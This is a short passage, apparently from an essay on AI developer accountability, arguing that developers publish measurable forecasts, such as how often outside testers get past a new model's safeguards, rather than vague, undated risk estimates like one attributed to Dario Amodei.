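Developers that are unsure about an outcome can still put numbers on it, either as a single estimate or as a range. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. That is a personal estimate about AI in general, with no date, so nobody could use it to hold Anthropic to anything. But a developer could also give ranges for narrower outcomes that it can measure repeatedly. For example, it could forecast that outside testers will get past a new model's safeguards in between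 1% and 4% of attempts, and then publish the result.
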